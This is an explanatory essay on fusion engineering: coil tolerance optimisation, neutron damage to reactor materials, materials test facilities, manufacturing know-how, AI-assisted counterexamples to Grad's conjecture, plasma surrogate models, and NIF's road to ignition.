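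Designers can look for a machine that tolerates inaccuracy instead of trying to build more accurately. Gallegos, Laljit and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this by computer in *An In-depth Study of Stochastic Stellarator Coil Optimization*. An optimisation program normally looks for the coils that would best reproduce the desired field if built perfectly. Theirs applied fifty different sets of random errors to each candidate design and looked for the coils with the best average result. They then tested those coils on 1,000 new sets of errors.

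The benefit depended heavily on the plasma. For NCSX, the new coils tolerated errors only 0.09 millimetres larger than ordinary coils did, averaged over a range of error sizes, which would not have saved the project. For two more recent plasma designs, the gains were 0.38 and 1.35 millimetres. The ordinary NCSX coils were apparently already about as tolerant as this method could make coils for that plasma.

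The study's most impressive figure is a 729% rise in a robustness score for the most sensitive of the three plasmas. The score is the field error of perfectly built coils divided by the average error of badly built ones, so it also improves when the perfect coils get worse. The score rose mostly because the error of the perfectly built coils grew more than fivefold. The average error of badly built coils fell by about a third, which is the change a builder would care about and is still useful.

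The program often did worse than ordinary optimisation when it used four sets of simulated errors instead of fifty, because it found coils that suited those four sets rather than errors in general. Reed described this danger of improving at an imperfect test. An AI with plenty of computing power could use many more sets, but they would all be based on its own assumptions about what goes wrong in a workshop. The study modelled the coils as infinitely thin wires with random bumps, and tested how well they reproduced the magnetic field, not how well the plasma held its heat.

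Choosing a plasma that tolerates larger construction errors may help more than refining the coils. Gallegos and colleagues cite calculations for a Chinese stellarator, CFQS, in which certain errors of up to about 10 millimetres had little effect. The calculations covered only errors that repeat symmetrically around the machine, which is a favourable case. Even so, tolerances differ more between plasma designs than the new method improved them for any one design. An AI that could search a far larger range of plasmas might find one that confines heat well and tolerates imprecise construction, though nobody yet knows how far these two aims conflict.

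Builders can also correct for errors after the coils are made. *Stochastic and a posteriori optimization to mitigate coil manufacturing errors* (2022) takes finished coils with random errors of 2 millimetres and calculates how to shift and rotate each one, and in some versions how to adjust its current, to bring the field closer to the intended one without reshaping the coils. The NCSX engineers had similarly planned to reposition their measured coils, but not to change the currents.

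Thea Energy, which grew out of the Princeton laboratory, has based its design on correcting errors with software. It wants to replace the twisted coils of a stellarator with flat ones, which are much easier to wind. A few large coils would go around the plasma, and hundreds of small ones would shape the field, with software setting the current in each. If a coil sits a few millimetres out of place, the software can change the currents in its neighbours to compensate. By 2025 the company had built and run an array of nine small magnets.

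There is a good physical reason to expect this to work. The fine detail in a magnetic field fades quickly with distance. Near a flat array of coils, a pattern that repeats every *L* metres shrinks over a distance *d* by a factor of

e^(−2πd/L).

Half a metre away, a field pattern that repeats every half metre has fallen to about a five-hundredth of its strength, but one that repeats every two metres still has about a fifth. The errors that reach the plasma are therefore mostly broad and smooth, and the small coils can cancel those without being very accurate. The disadvantage is that hundreds of superconducting magnets need hundreds of current supplies and many more connections that can fail. One of the main recommendations from NCSX was to use fewer parts. A test of nine magnets can't show whether the looser tolerances are worth the added parts.

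Better design can probably remove most of the problem of error fields. A plasma less sensitive to field errors, coils optimised for realistic errors, and adjustable currents should together let builders work to tolerances of several millimetres, where NCSX needed one and a half. Parts that have to fit together are harder, because adjusting a current cannot close a gap between two pieces of steel. NCSX's designers planned spacers between the three sections of the vessel, which machinists would finish only after measuring the actual gaps. This makes a misfit much less likely but lengthens the schedule, because machinists cannot finish a spacer until the sections on either side of it have been built. Tolerances cannot prevent cracks like those in ITER's cooling pipes, because chlorine on the surface can crack a pipe that matches its drawing exactly.

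## Materials and manufacturing know-how

A part that matches its drawing when installed may no longer match it a few years later. In a fusion power plant, neutrons make steel swell, harden and turn brittle, and designers have to choose the steel before anyone has seen this happen in such a plant. Engineers measure the dose in *displacements per atom* (dpa), the average number of times radiation has knocked each atom out of place. Królas, Praena and colleagues (2024) give about 1 dpa for ITER over its whole life and 20 to 50 for a demonstration power plant, so ITER could run perfectly for decades without showing whether a power plant's wall would last.

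### What fusion neutrons do to metal

A neutron from deuterium-tritium fusion carries about 14 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, compared with about 2 MeV for a typical fission neutron. When a fusion neutron hits an atom in steel, that atom recoils and knocks others loose, and those knock loose still more. Most of them fall back into place almost at once. The rest leave empty sites, called vacancies, and end up wedged between other atoms.

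The wedged atoms cluster into obstacles that make the metal harder and more likely to crack than bend. The vacancies gather into tiny cavities, which make the metal swell. *Irradiation-Induced Defects and Functional Regulation in Metallic Materials* explains that swelling stays low at first, while most defects cancel each other out or disappear into existing flaws. Once stable cavities have formed, swelling may grow roughly in proportion to the dose. A short test can therefore make a steel look much better than it is.

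Fusion neutrons also produce helium inside the metal. In iron, the main reaction needs a neutron with at least about 3.7 MeV, more than most fission neutrons have. In *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials*, Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues (2013) calculated that a year at full power in a conceptual plant with 3 gigawatts of thermal power would leave about 140 helium atoms per million iron atoms in the innermost wall. The helium collects in the cavities, which it helps to stabilise, and along the boundaries between the metal's crystal grains, which it weakens.

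Tungsten, the leading candidate for the surface that faces the plasma, produces only about 4 helium atoms per million in the same year. But within three years the neutrons turn about 2% of the tungsten into rhenium, which can help form brittle particles. More helium arrives from the plasma. *Atomistic Mechanisms and Temperature-Dependent Criteria of Trap Mutation in Vacancy–Helium Clusters* describes how this helium gathers into bubbles that burst and leave blisters, pinholes and a fine "fuzz" on the surface. According to *Study on radiation damage of tungsten-based targets induced by deuterium ions*, no first-wall material yet meets all of a reactor's requirements.

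Some of this can be worked out on paper. Gilbert and colleagues estimated how much helium a metal can hold before its grain boundaries fail:

helium limit = 3ν ÷ (a × n).

Here ν is the number of helium atoms that a unit area of boundary can hold, *a* is the width of a grain and *n* is the number of metal atoms per unit volume. For iron with grains half a micrometre wide, the limit is about 765 helium atoms per million, which the wall would reach in about six years. Their earlier estimate was four years. The new one is longer because they recognised that boundaries already contain gaps where helium can sit, and calculated the energy needed to put it there.

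This is progress made without an irradiation test. But the model assumes that all the helium reaches the boundaries, and doubling the grain width halves the limit. Such calculations also depend heavily on measured data. In the same paper, Gilbert and colleagues switched to newer software and nuclear data, and their estimate of the damage rate in tungsten rose from about 4.5 to 14.5 dpa a year.

### Imperfect substitutes

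Nobody has an intense source of fusion neutrons for testing materials, so researchers use other kinds of radiation. The table shows how long each would take to reach 50 dpa. The rates come from *Intermediate energy proton irradiation* (Jepeal, Snead and Hartwig, 2020), *Overview of the DONES Experimental Programme* (Ibarra, Cara and colleagues, 2025), and *Predicting structural material degradation in advanced nuclear reactors with ion irradiation* (Taller, VanCoevering and colleagues, 2021).

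| Source | Damage rate | Time to 50 dpa | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission reactor, slow neutrons | About 5 dpa a year | 10 years | Too little helium |
| Fission reactor, fast neutrons | About 20 dpa a year | 2.5 years | Too little helium, and few reactors available |
| IFMIF-DONES, under construction | At least 17 dpa a year at full power | Under 3 years | Room for only 0.1 litre of samples at this rate |
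| Proton beam (calculated) | 0.1 to 1 dpa a day | 7 weeks to 16 months | Samples 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres thick |
| Iron-ion beam | About 60 dpa a day | 20 hours | Damage only micrometres deep |

Neutrons from a fission reactor pass through thick samples, so engineers can stretch and break the metal afterwards to measure its strength. But a fusion plant typically makes 10 to 100 times as much helium in the metal as a fission reactor does for the same number of displaced atoms. *Introducing the MIT PSFC LMNT Facility* (Hartwig, Ferry and Wainwright, 2025) reports that reactors with slow neutrons make about 100 times too much rhenium in tungsten. The samples also become radioactive and may need months or years to cool before anyone can examine them properly.

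Ion beams damage steel much faster than reactors do. Taller and colleagues reproduced the cavities found in a steel called T91 after about two years in BOR-60, a Russian test reactor, in about a day by firing iron and helium ions at fresh samples. The steel has to be hotter at these higher damage rates. At a thousand times the normal rate, vacancies and loose atoms tend to meet and cancel out before they can cluster, and the extra heat helps them move.

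The standard rule called for an extra 120°C, but the cavities matched with about 70°C extra. This seems to be because trapped helium helps cavities form, and helps more at the reactor's slower damage rate. The beam also had to supply about 18 times as much helium per displacement as the reactor had made, because in a single day much of the helium stays stuck elsewhere in the steel. Taller and colleagues' computer model gave the 70°C figure only with suitable values for the number and strength of the helium traps, and they chose the number of traps to fit the cavities they had seen. An AI without the reactor samples would have had to get these values right from theory.

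The match was also limited to an early stage of swelling. In the coldest pair of samples, the reactor steel had swollen by 0.016% and the ion-beam steel by 0.012%, a difference within the likely measurement error. But the reactor steel contained nearly seven times as many of the smallest bubbles. That may not matter at such low swelling, but larger cavities can grow from those bubbles.

Researchers disagree about how close they are to relying on ion-beam tests. University of Michigan's *New approach to qualifying nuclear reactor components rolling out* (2026) announced in February that the team would present its method to the nuclear industry in March. ASME's *Ion Beams Speed Qualification for Nuclear Materials* reports that the team can also estimate strength by pressing a tiny point into the damaged layer, and that the results agree well with models. But MIT Plasma Science and Fusion Center's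 *The Neutron-Ion Handshake* says that a general match between ion and neutron damage "remains elusive". Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is paying for the MIT project, which aims to find the right beam settings for five materials. The ions also distort the results by lodging in the metal as extra atoms. *Opportunities and limitations for ion beams in radiation effects studies* (2018) recommends ion energies of 10 to 50 MeV as a compromise among several such effects.

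High-energy protons might avoid the depth problem. Jepeal and colleagues irradiated a nickel alloy 0.25 millimetres thick, and its strength changed much as it does in a reactor. The beam can damage the sample only as fast as the resulting heat can escape, so doubling the thickness cuts the maximum damage rate to about a quarter. MIT's existing equipment delivers roughly 0.01 dpa a day, so 50 dpa would take almost 14 years. MIT Plasma Science and Fusion Center's *Schmidt Laboratory for Materials in Nuclear Technologies (LMNT)* describes MIT's new laboratory, which will have a more powerful machine. The first plans were for doses of about 1 to 10 dpa.

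IFMIF-DONES, in Escúzar in southern Spain, should come closest to the conditions inside a fusion reactor. It will fire deuterium nuclei at a curtain of liquid lithium, releasing neutrons with energies similar to those from fusion. The region with the most intense neutron radiation will hold 32 capsules, each with 80 to 120 small specimens. Researchers could then see displacement damage and helium build up together, in roughly the same proportions as in a reactor, in specimens they can pull apart.

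In September 2026, builders were still preparing the ground for the main building of IFMIF-DONES, the fusion materials testing facility in Escúzar, Granada, according to Europa Press' *Comienzan en Escúzar (Granada) las obras del edificio*. Europa Press' *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras* reported in June that the building should be ready for its final components at the end of 2029. Ibarra and colleagues expected start-up in 2029 and regular operation in 2034. Even on that schedule, the first samples would reach 50 displacements per atom (dpa), a measure of radiation damage, in about 2037. Hartwig and colleagues point out that companies planning plants for the 2030s have to choose their materials in the 2020s.

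### A five-year test

Suppose a wall must withstand 50 dpa and the only suitable neutron source delivers 10 dpa a year. The test takes

50 dpa ÷ 10 dpa a year = 5 years,

however fast anyone thinks. If the steel fails and the designers only then choose another, they wait ten.

Testing many steels together avoids the second wait. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of surviving. Testing them one at a time would take an average of ten attempts, or 50 years. With twenty candidates in the source at once, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, after five years. If a superintelligence could choose candidates with a 30% chance each, testing five together would give about an 83% chance that at least one survives. *Reinventing the beam*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes work on irradiating large numbers of samples with ions, which could help choose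 the candidates.

But this calculation assumes that the steels fail independently. All twenty are mostly iron, so they make similar amounts of helium and may share the same fault. Space for specimens is also limited. Each steel needs dozens of specimens to cover different temperatures and kinds of test, so even a few thousand specimens may cover fewer than a hundred steels. Results from a specimen small enough for a capsule are also of little use for predicting how a large welded panel will behave.

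A faster source would shorten the five years directly, but its tests would be less realistic. A power plant's wall would receive up to about 15 dpa a year. Results from a source that delivers 50 dpa in a day need corrections for temperature and helium, and researchers have to check those corrections against slower tests. IFMIF-DONES needs much smaller corrections because it is hardly faster than the plant.

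Better models could replace some of the exposure, but today's have little data to learn from. Kim and Yang (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction*, trained a machine-learning model on published swelling measurements from a set of 311. Its average error on measurements held back from training was 1.8 percentage points. The errors were fairly small up to 50 dpa, but their spread grew rapidly above that dose. For one stainless steel at about 220 dpa, the model predicted 22.6% swelling, but the measured value was 38.2%. For another, it predicted 4.5%, but the measured value was 17.9%.

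Kim and Yang's main contribution was to give each prediction an error range. They set aside some of the measurements, checked how far the model's predictions were from them, and made the range wide enough to cover a chosen share of the errors, such as 90%. The method then guarantees that about 90% of new measurements will fall inside the range, provided they come from the same population as the old ones. Measurements from a fusion reactor's wall would come from a different population, because every steel in Kim and Yang's data contained at least 14.9% chromium, while the steels proposed for fusion contain about 10%, and no sample came from a fusion plant.

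Other models have the same limit. *Machine learning method to determine concentrations of structural defects in irradiated materials* (2025) describes a neural network trained on physics simulations. The network works under new conditions only if they lie within the range of its training data. *Physics-informed neural network for predicting fatigue life* (2025) notes that conventional machine-learning models generalise poorly from limited data, and that few irradiation fatigue tests exist because they are slow and expensive. A superintelligence would surely do better than a model fitted to 311 measurements. It could calculate more of the damage from the behaviour of individual atoms, though simulating years of swelling atom by atom takes far more computing power than simulating one collision.

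Combining these methods may save the most time. *An approach to combine neutron and ion irradiation data* proposes using neutron tests at low doses, ion tests at high doses and simulation to connect them. If neutron tests to 10 dpa were enough, the five-year test would take one year. But swelling can start late, so a steel that looks sound at 10 dpa may still fail at 40 dpa.

Designers can also rely less on the test. In Gilbert and colleagues' plant, the inner wall has about 400 helium atoms per million after three years, but a steel plate behind the tritium-making layer has barely one. Only the parts in front need to withstand the worst damage, and robots could replace those.

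The test doesn't have to finish before the plant starts, either. If samples enter the source three years before the plant opens and both take 10 dpa a year, the samples stay 30 dpa ahead of the wall. Operators would see a problem in the samples three years before it appeared in the wall. If the steel lasted only 20 dpa, they would have to change the panels every two years instead of every five. That could ruin the plant's finances, but it wouldn't stop the first machine from working.

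### Making tritium

Breeding tritium is also untested at scale. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron to make another from lithium. Some neutrons escape through gaps or are absorbed by the steel, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when hit by a fast one.

The margin in tritium production is small. A plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than Linow's estimate of the world's stock. If it made 5% less than it burned, its operators would have to find almost 3 kilograms elsewhere every year. Whether the plant has enough tritium depends on nuclear data, on every opening in the wall and on how much tritium stays trapped in the equipment.

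Ibarra and colleagues list four European designs for the breeding layer, three with liquid lead and lithium and one with solid pebbles. They plan to test a small mock-up at IFMIF-DONES. The test could show how tritium moves through the materials, but not whether a whole plant would make enough tritium, which depends on how many neutrons are lost throughout the machine.

### From a sample to a product

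Steel for a fusion reactor must survive neutron bombardment, and steelworks must be able to produce it by the tonne. *A multi-scale microstructure to address the strength-ductility trade off* favours conventional production because new processes and supply chains take a lot of time and money to develop.

The high-temperature superconducting tape in CFS's magnets shows how long that step can take. Physicists discovered this family of superconductors in 1986, and small samples soon carried large currents. But the material is a brittle ceramic, and current passes poorly between crystals that point in different directions. The current that can cross a boundary falls roughly as

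e^(−θ/θ₀),

where θ is the angle between the crystals and θ₀ is a few degrees. If θ₀ is 4 degrees, a misalignment of 12 degrees leaves only 5% of the current. A good tape therefore needs crystals that line up almost perfectly along its whole length.

In the 1990s, researchers learned to grow such layers on flexible metal strips, at first a few centimetres long. In 2008, some 22 years after the original discovery, the American manufacturer SuperPower made a tape more than a kilometre long. CFS and MIT's 2021 prototype coil used 267 kilometres of tape.

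Long tapes are hard to make because one bad spot can spoil the whole piece. If each metre has a 1% chance of a serious defect, a 100-metre tape has a 37% chance of being sound, and a kilometre-long tape has a 0.004% chance. For nine in ten kilometre-long tapes to be sound, the factory must cut serious defects to about one in 10,000 metres. That requires steady control of temperature, gas and speed for hours on end, but no new physics. Weak demand also slowed the work, so it could have taken less than the 22 years it did. An AI could probably have made it much faster, because a tape factory produces new measurements with every metre.

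### What the papers left out

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, first announced in Canada. He found that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one, and some laboratories failed despite such contact.

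One problem was the length of an electrical lead. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser kept the lead short without knowing that its length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. Once somebody understood that it mattered, they could explain it in a sentence. Some laboratories also withheld information from their rivals, which is secrecy rather than unwritten skill. A superintelligence that knew electronics might have suspected the lead straight away if it could see the apparatus.

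Chip makers deal with the same problem by copying whole plants. Under Intel's Copy Exactly policy, engineers moving a manufacturing process to a new factory reproduce everything that might affect the result, unless copying is impossible or a change has an overwhelming benefit. They do this because they can't be sure which details matter, even in one of the most closely measured industries in the world. This works well for a second factory, but the builders of the first fusion plant will have no earlier plant to copy.

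In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Dan Wang, a writer on technology and industry, divides technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, or know-how. He thinks know-how matters more than tools, which any firm with enough money can buy. Someone who has never cooked may produce a poor meal even with a fine kitchen and a detailed recipe. A chip company likewise needs people who know how to store wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage.

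Wang also argues that this knowledge disappears when factories close. At Ise in Japan, caretakers tear down a wooden shrine every 20 years and rebuild it, partly so that older builders can teach younger ones. Making machine parts or chips presumably depends even more on this kind of teaching. Wang's argument implies that reactor builders would still need years of learning even if they had perfect drawings. Similarly, the teams building NCSX needed far less labour for each coil once they had practised.

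### Can machines learn the know-how?

Measurements may still capture knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, the operator of the food-box press in the first section holds the mould shut for a few extra seconds. The press can log the time, a camera can measure the lids, and an AI can connect the two without asking the operator. Once one machine has learned a skill, engineers can copy it to a thousand others, and the skill remains available even if people move to other projects, as NCSX's engineers did.

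There is some recent evidence that AI can pick up practical know-how, though it comes from fairly simple tasks. Ibarra and colleagues describe a test rig for IFMIF-DONES where researchers trained a neural network on real operating data to imitate the flow of argon gas. A second program practised on this imitation until it could keep the pressure within strict limits. The robot company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant, and that the forearm was the part of the robot that failed most often. Loading sheet metal takes much less skill than winding a magnet or welding a vacuum vessel, and neither case shows that AI can already pick up the know-how a reactor needs.

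Even a more intelligent reader can't learn from records alone the effect of something that never varies in them. If every successful builder keeps the lead short, the data contains no lasers with long leads, so nobody can learn from it that the length matters. A factory that copies exactly removes this kind of variation on purpose. An AI would have to work out the effect by reasoning, or change something deliberately and see what happens.

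The cost of learning from manufacturing mistakes depends on the part. A tape factory can try a new setting on a few metres. SPARC's eighteen main magnets contain 288 steel plates, so its builders can use mistakes in the early plates to improve later ones. ITER's vacuum vessel has only nine sectors, and suppliers had already delivered several before its builders learned what could go wrong.

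## How well calculation predicts a whole fusion machine

A reactor whose parts all match their drawings can still underperform if its designers miscalculated how the plasma, magnets and walls would behave together. AI has recently made rapid progress on the theory behind these calculations. In September 2026, mathematicians working with AI models disproved Grad's conjecture, a 1967 claim that cast doubt on whether a perfect stellarator plasma could exist even in theory.

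### Grad's conjecture

Hot plasma pushes outwards. To hold it still, the magnetic field must push back equally hard at every point, so the field and the plasma have to satisfy

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇ · B = 0.

Here *B* is the magnetic field and *p* is the pressure, in units that remove the constants. The term ∇p is how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. The term ∇ × B is the electric current in the plasma, so the left-hand side of the first equation is the force that the field exerts on that current. The second equation means that field lines have no ends.

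The magnetic force always acts at right angles to the field, so it can't balance a change of pressure along a field line. Each line therefore stays on a surface of constant pressure. For good confinement, these surfaces should be nested, with the highest pressure in the middle.

Such solutions are fairly easy to find for an ideal tokamak, which looks the same all the way round, but a stellarator lacks this symmetry. The mathematician Harold Grad thought smooth solutions were very unlikely to exist in general without it. The problem arises at the surfaces where field lines close on themselves, which are also the surfaces that coil errors break into islands. The plasma must meet an extra condition on each of these surfaces, and they can lie arbitrarily close together. This seemed to force the pressure to flatten around every one.

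The modern version of the conjecture concerns smooth solutions with nested pressure surfaces and a magnetic field that is zero nowhere, except perhaps along the central line. Under the conjecture, such a solution must have mirror, rotational or helical symmetry if genuinely different solutions lie close to it. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) found the first exceptions in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*. They planned the proof in detail in July and used three AI models to fill in the technical details and write a version that a computer could check. Their field would make a poor stellarator because its lines circle the plasma the short way and never go round the central hole.

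Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, then published solutions simple enough to write out in ordinary algebra. GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model, found them, and Landreman confirmed every equation by hand. The simpler family, as Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, explains, comes from taking a symmetric solution *B₀* and stretching it by different amounts in two horizontal directions:

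B(x) = A B₀(A⁻¹x).

Stretching by the matrix *A* would normally spoil the balance of forces, but here the pull of the bent field lines in each direction is proportional to the distance from the centre in that direction. Stretching preserves this pattern, and a smooth pressure can balance it.

In this family every field line twists exactly twice and closes after a single trip round the hole. Although the mathematics is exact, this is close to the worst case for a builder because the twist never changes from one surface to the next. That makes *s* zero in the formula for island width, so even a tiny coil error could break up the surfaces. Landreman's second family tolerates coil errors better. In one example the twist rises from 2.2869 turns at the centre to about 2.2878 at the edge, and no line in that range closes in fewer than about 70 trips.

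Landreman finds it "reassuring" to know for certain that such plasmas can exist in principle, and expects the formulas to be useful for testing computer codes. A code should be able to reproduce a known exact answer. Some of the main stellarator codes assume nested surfaces from the start. By November, *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, 2026) had extended the result to doughnuts tied in any knot, although engineers are unlikely to use such shapes.

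The solutions leave most of a reactor designer's questions open. They give the field inside the plasma but not the coils that would produce it. The forces balance, but the balance may be unstable, like that of a pencil standing on its point. The equations leave out turbulence and the reactor wall. Landreman also lists unsolved mathematical questions, such as whether an exact solution can have quasisymmetry, a property that helps a stellarator hold on to its particles. The famous question that AI settled had hardly delayed the builders. Wendelstein 7-X had already been running for more than ten years, because its designers needed only good surfaces rather than perfect ones.

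### Fast copies of slow simulations

Turbulence is a more practical problem, because small swirls in the plasma carry heat out to the walls. To calculate how much, physicists track how many particles are at each position and velocity, using three dimensions for position and two for velocity. One such simulation can need a grid of 11 million points and more than 30,000 time steps to cover just one of the thousands of sets of conditions that designers want answers for.

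A *surrogate model* is a fast machine-learning model trained to reproduce the output of a slow physics simulation. Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained one, *GyroSwin*, on 241 runs of a turbulence code called GKW, and it is about a thousand times faster than the code. They tested its predictions of average heat flow on five runs outside the range of its training conditions. The smallest of the three GyroSwin models trained on all 241 runs had a typical error of 17 in their units. The largest had an error of about 26, though it followed the turbulence for longer. The simplified physics model that designers often use had an error of 95, and predicting no heat flow at all would give an error of about 125.

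Another surrogate, HEAT-ML, works out which parts of SPARC's wall are shielded from the worst heat because they lie in the magnetic shadow of other parts. SciTechDaily reports that it takes milliseconds, while the original calculation took half an hour. The model needs only the plasma current, a measure of the magnetic field's twist near the edge, and the field's angles, according to *Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components using HEAT code* (2025). Its developers eventually want to use it for control while the machine runs. The original calculation would be too slow for that, because a full-power SPARC pulse should last about ten seconds.

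However fast it is, a surrogate learns from a code and not from the plasma. Its total error has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − code) + (code − reality).

Training on more simulation runs can bring the surrogate closer to the code, but it doesn't correct the code's own errors. If the code overestimates the heat leak by 20% and the surrogate matches the code to within 2 percentage points, the surrogate's estimate is still 18% to 22% too high. GyroSwin, for example, was trained on GKW runs that used a simplified treatment of electrons. This treatment leaves out the turbulence that electrons drive themselves, so even a perfect copy of those runs would leave it out. Paischer and colleagues list this among the model's limits, and add that its errors build up as it steps forward in time.

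A surrogate can also add errors of its own. The one in *Neural operator surrogate models of plasma edge simulations* (2025) predicted moderate heat loads on the wall well but consistently underestimated the highest ones, which matter most to a wall designer. According to *Latent Space Mapping* (2025), the untreated heat from a reactor's exhaust is orders of magnitude more than the best materials can take, so most of it has to leave the plasma as light before it reaches the wall.

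Measurements can make up for some of this. On KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, researchers controlled the exhaust during a real pulse by using a surrogate trained on simulations to estimate the heat reaching the wall. *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor* (2025) calls this the first demonstration of its kind. But the surrogate received live readings from the machine, which the designer of an unbuilt reactor doesn't have.

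Engineers try to combine calculation and measurement in a *digital twin*, a computer model of one machine that they update with data from it. Enlit World's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems partners on SPARC digital twin* reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is making one of SPARC with help from Siemens. A Siemens executive says in the article that combining manufacturing data with AI and thousands of simulated scenarios removes "guesswork". The manufacturing data should help, because the Wendelstein team predicted its machine's magnetic field very accurately once it had measured the finished coils. The simulated scenarios help less if the model behind them all leaves something out. Until SPARC runs, its twin will contain no measurements of SPARC's plasma.

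The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is building STELLAR-AI, a platform to run and analyse simulations faster. It should launch fully in 2027, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory plans launch new AI project* (2026), so its effect on reactor design can only be predicted for now.

### Ten years late at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the best-documented case of a large fusion machine whose builders trusted their simulations. Its lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about 2 millimetres wide, and the recoil drives the rest of the shell inwards onto the fuel. Models developed over many years of lower-energy experiments predicted that 1.8-megajoule pulses should ignite the fuel, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear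 fusion among its accomplishments?*.

The laser met its specification, but the fuel did not ignite. When the three-year ignition campaign ended in September 2012, the best shots had released about 2 kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of the laser energy. Earlier that year, the Department of Energy had asked outside reviewers to estimate the chance of success by December, according to its *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012). A separate review panel objected that deadlines for this kind of discovery were often "unrealistic".

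Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* quotes Chris Deeney, an official at the agency that funds NIF, on the cause: "Clearly the codes are not exactly replicating the reality of the implosion experiments." The campaign's schedule had assumed that the codes would predict the experiments well, though NIF's designers had no earlier ignition to check them against. Deeney was less worried about the codes for nuclear weapons, because officials could check those against many past nuclear tests.

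A review in July 2012 found that the shell was either moving too slowly or mixing with the fuel, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. Both problems are hard to predict because an implosion magnifies small errors. Suppose the shell has to shrink to 1/*C* of its starting radius, and one patch moves slightly faster than the rest. By the end,

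distance ahead ÷ final radius = speed error × (C − 1).

When *C* is 30 and the speed error is 1%, the patch is ahead by 29% of the final radius, and the ball of fuel is badly lopsided. Small errors matter even more for ripples on the shell, because ripples grow exponentially. If a simulation predicts that a ripple will grow by a factor of e⁶ and the true factor is e⁷, the exponent is off by one part in seven, but the ripple is nearly three times as large as predicted.

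These faults also made one another worse. The first design kept the fuel relatively cool to make it easier to compress, but this made the shell more prone to ripples. The abstract of *Ignition at NIF* lists instability, mixing, poor symmetry and possible early heating of the fuel by fast electrons, and makes their "complex interplay" a main theme. The extremely thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place also disturbed the implosion much more than the designers had expected.

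Experiments then corrected the design piece by piece. Callahan (2024), who designed targets for NIF, says the team repeatedly guessed what was limiting the yield, designed a target to address it, and made rapid progress until it hit the next limit. In 2013 the team strengthened the early part of the laser pulse. This reduced compression somewhat but made the shell more stable, and yields rose about tenfold. Later designs replaced the plastic shell with diamond and used larger capsules. In 2016 an official review doubted whether NIF would ever ignite, so experts' forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

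In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules. The team tried to repeat it several times that autumn, but the best attempt yielded only about half as much, largely because the capsules had different flaws. Hurricane (2023), the programme's chief scientist, counts the August shot as ignition in the physical sense because the fuel had begun to heat itself faster than it lost heat. A shot in December 2022 achieved a target gain above one. He concludes that implosions were more sensitive to the quality of the target and the laser pulse than the team had originally thought.

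A superintelligence could probably have shortened those ten years. The physics of a plastic membrane was well understood, and a careful reasoner might have included it from the start. A superintelligence would surely also have given odds instead of a date. But better modelling was only one of the improvements that AIP lists from the programme's own review. The others include much better capsules and a rise in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules, and people had to make the capsules and upgrade the laser whatever the codes predicted.

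### A forecast that came true

By 2022 the laboratory had a better way of forecasting, which combined physics simulations with results from earlier shots. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team used a neural network in place of the slow simulation code so that they could try many combinations of possible flaws. They kept the combinations that matched the results of earlier shots, then calculated how a new design would perform with similar flaws. Before the December 2022 shot, the model gave a probability of more than 70% that the target would release more energy than the laser delivered.

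DSIAC, a US defence information centre, says a set of simulations run before the shot put the odds of success at only slightly better than 50-50. One success can't show which figure was closer, because it is only 1.4 times as likely at 70% as at 50%. The method's more important advance was to learn about the flaws from experiments. It worked on a design very similar to ones the team had already fired, so its success is no evidence that the same method could have predicted ignition in 2009, before there were any shots to learn from.

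The codes have since passed a harder test. NIF's diamond shells contain a thin layer of tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. High-resolution simulations suggested that the sharp edges of this layer caused much of the mixing. Daniel Clark, a physicist at the laboratory, reported that making the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually might double the yield. *Demonstration of mix mitigation and record performance using continuous dopant targets* describes a test of such capsules. The yield was up to 2.2 times that of the closest comparable older shot, according to the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (iXBT, November 2026).

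The agreement is impressive but partly luck. The better of the two shots with the new capsule was the 8.6-megajoule record, so the older shot must have yielded about 3.9 megajoules. The other new-capsule shot appears to be LLNL's earlier 5-megajoule shot of the same design. If so, the new capsule raised the yield by a factor of 2.2 in the record shot and 1.3 in the earlier one. Simulation identified the right change to make but could not predict how well any particular capsule would perform.

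Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still gave 8.6 megajoules as the record in March, and so did iXBT in late November.

### SPARC, the next test

SPARC will test whether people can predict the performance of a magnetic machine better than NIF's designers predicted theirs. In 2020 SPARC's designers calculated its gain, Q, in two ways. A formula fitted to measurements from many earlier tokamaks gave a Q of about 11, with 140 megawatts of fusion power. A model built from the physics of turbulence gave about 9. The highest Q any tokamak has achieved is about 0.67, at the Joint European Torus in 1997, so both calculations extrapolate a long way.

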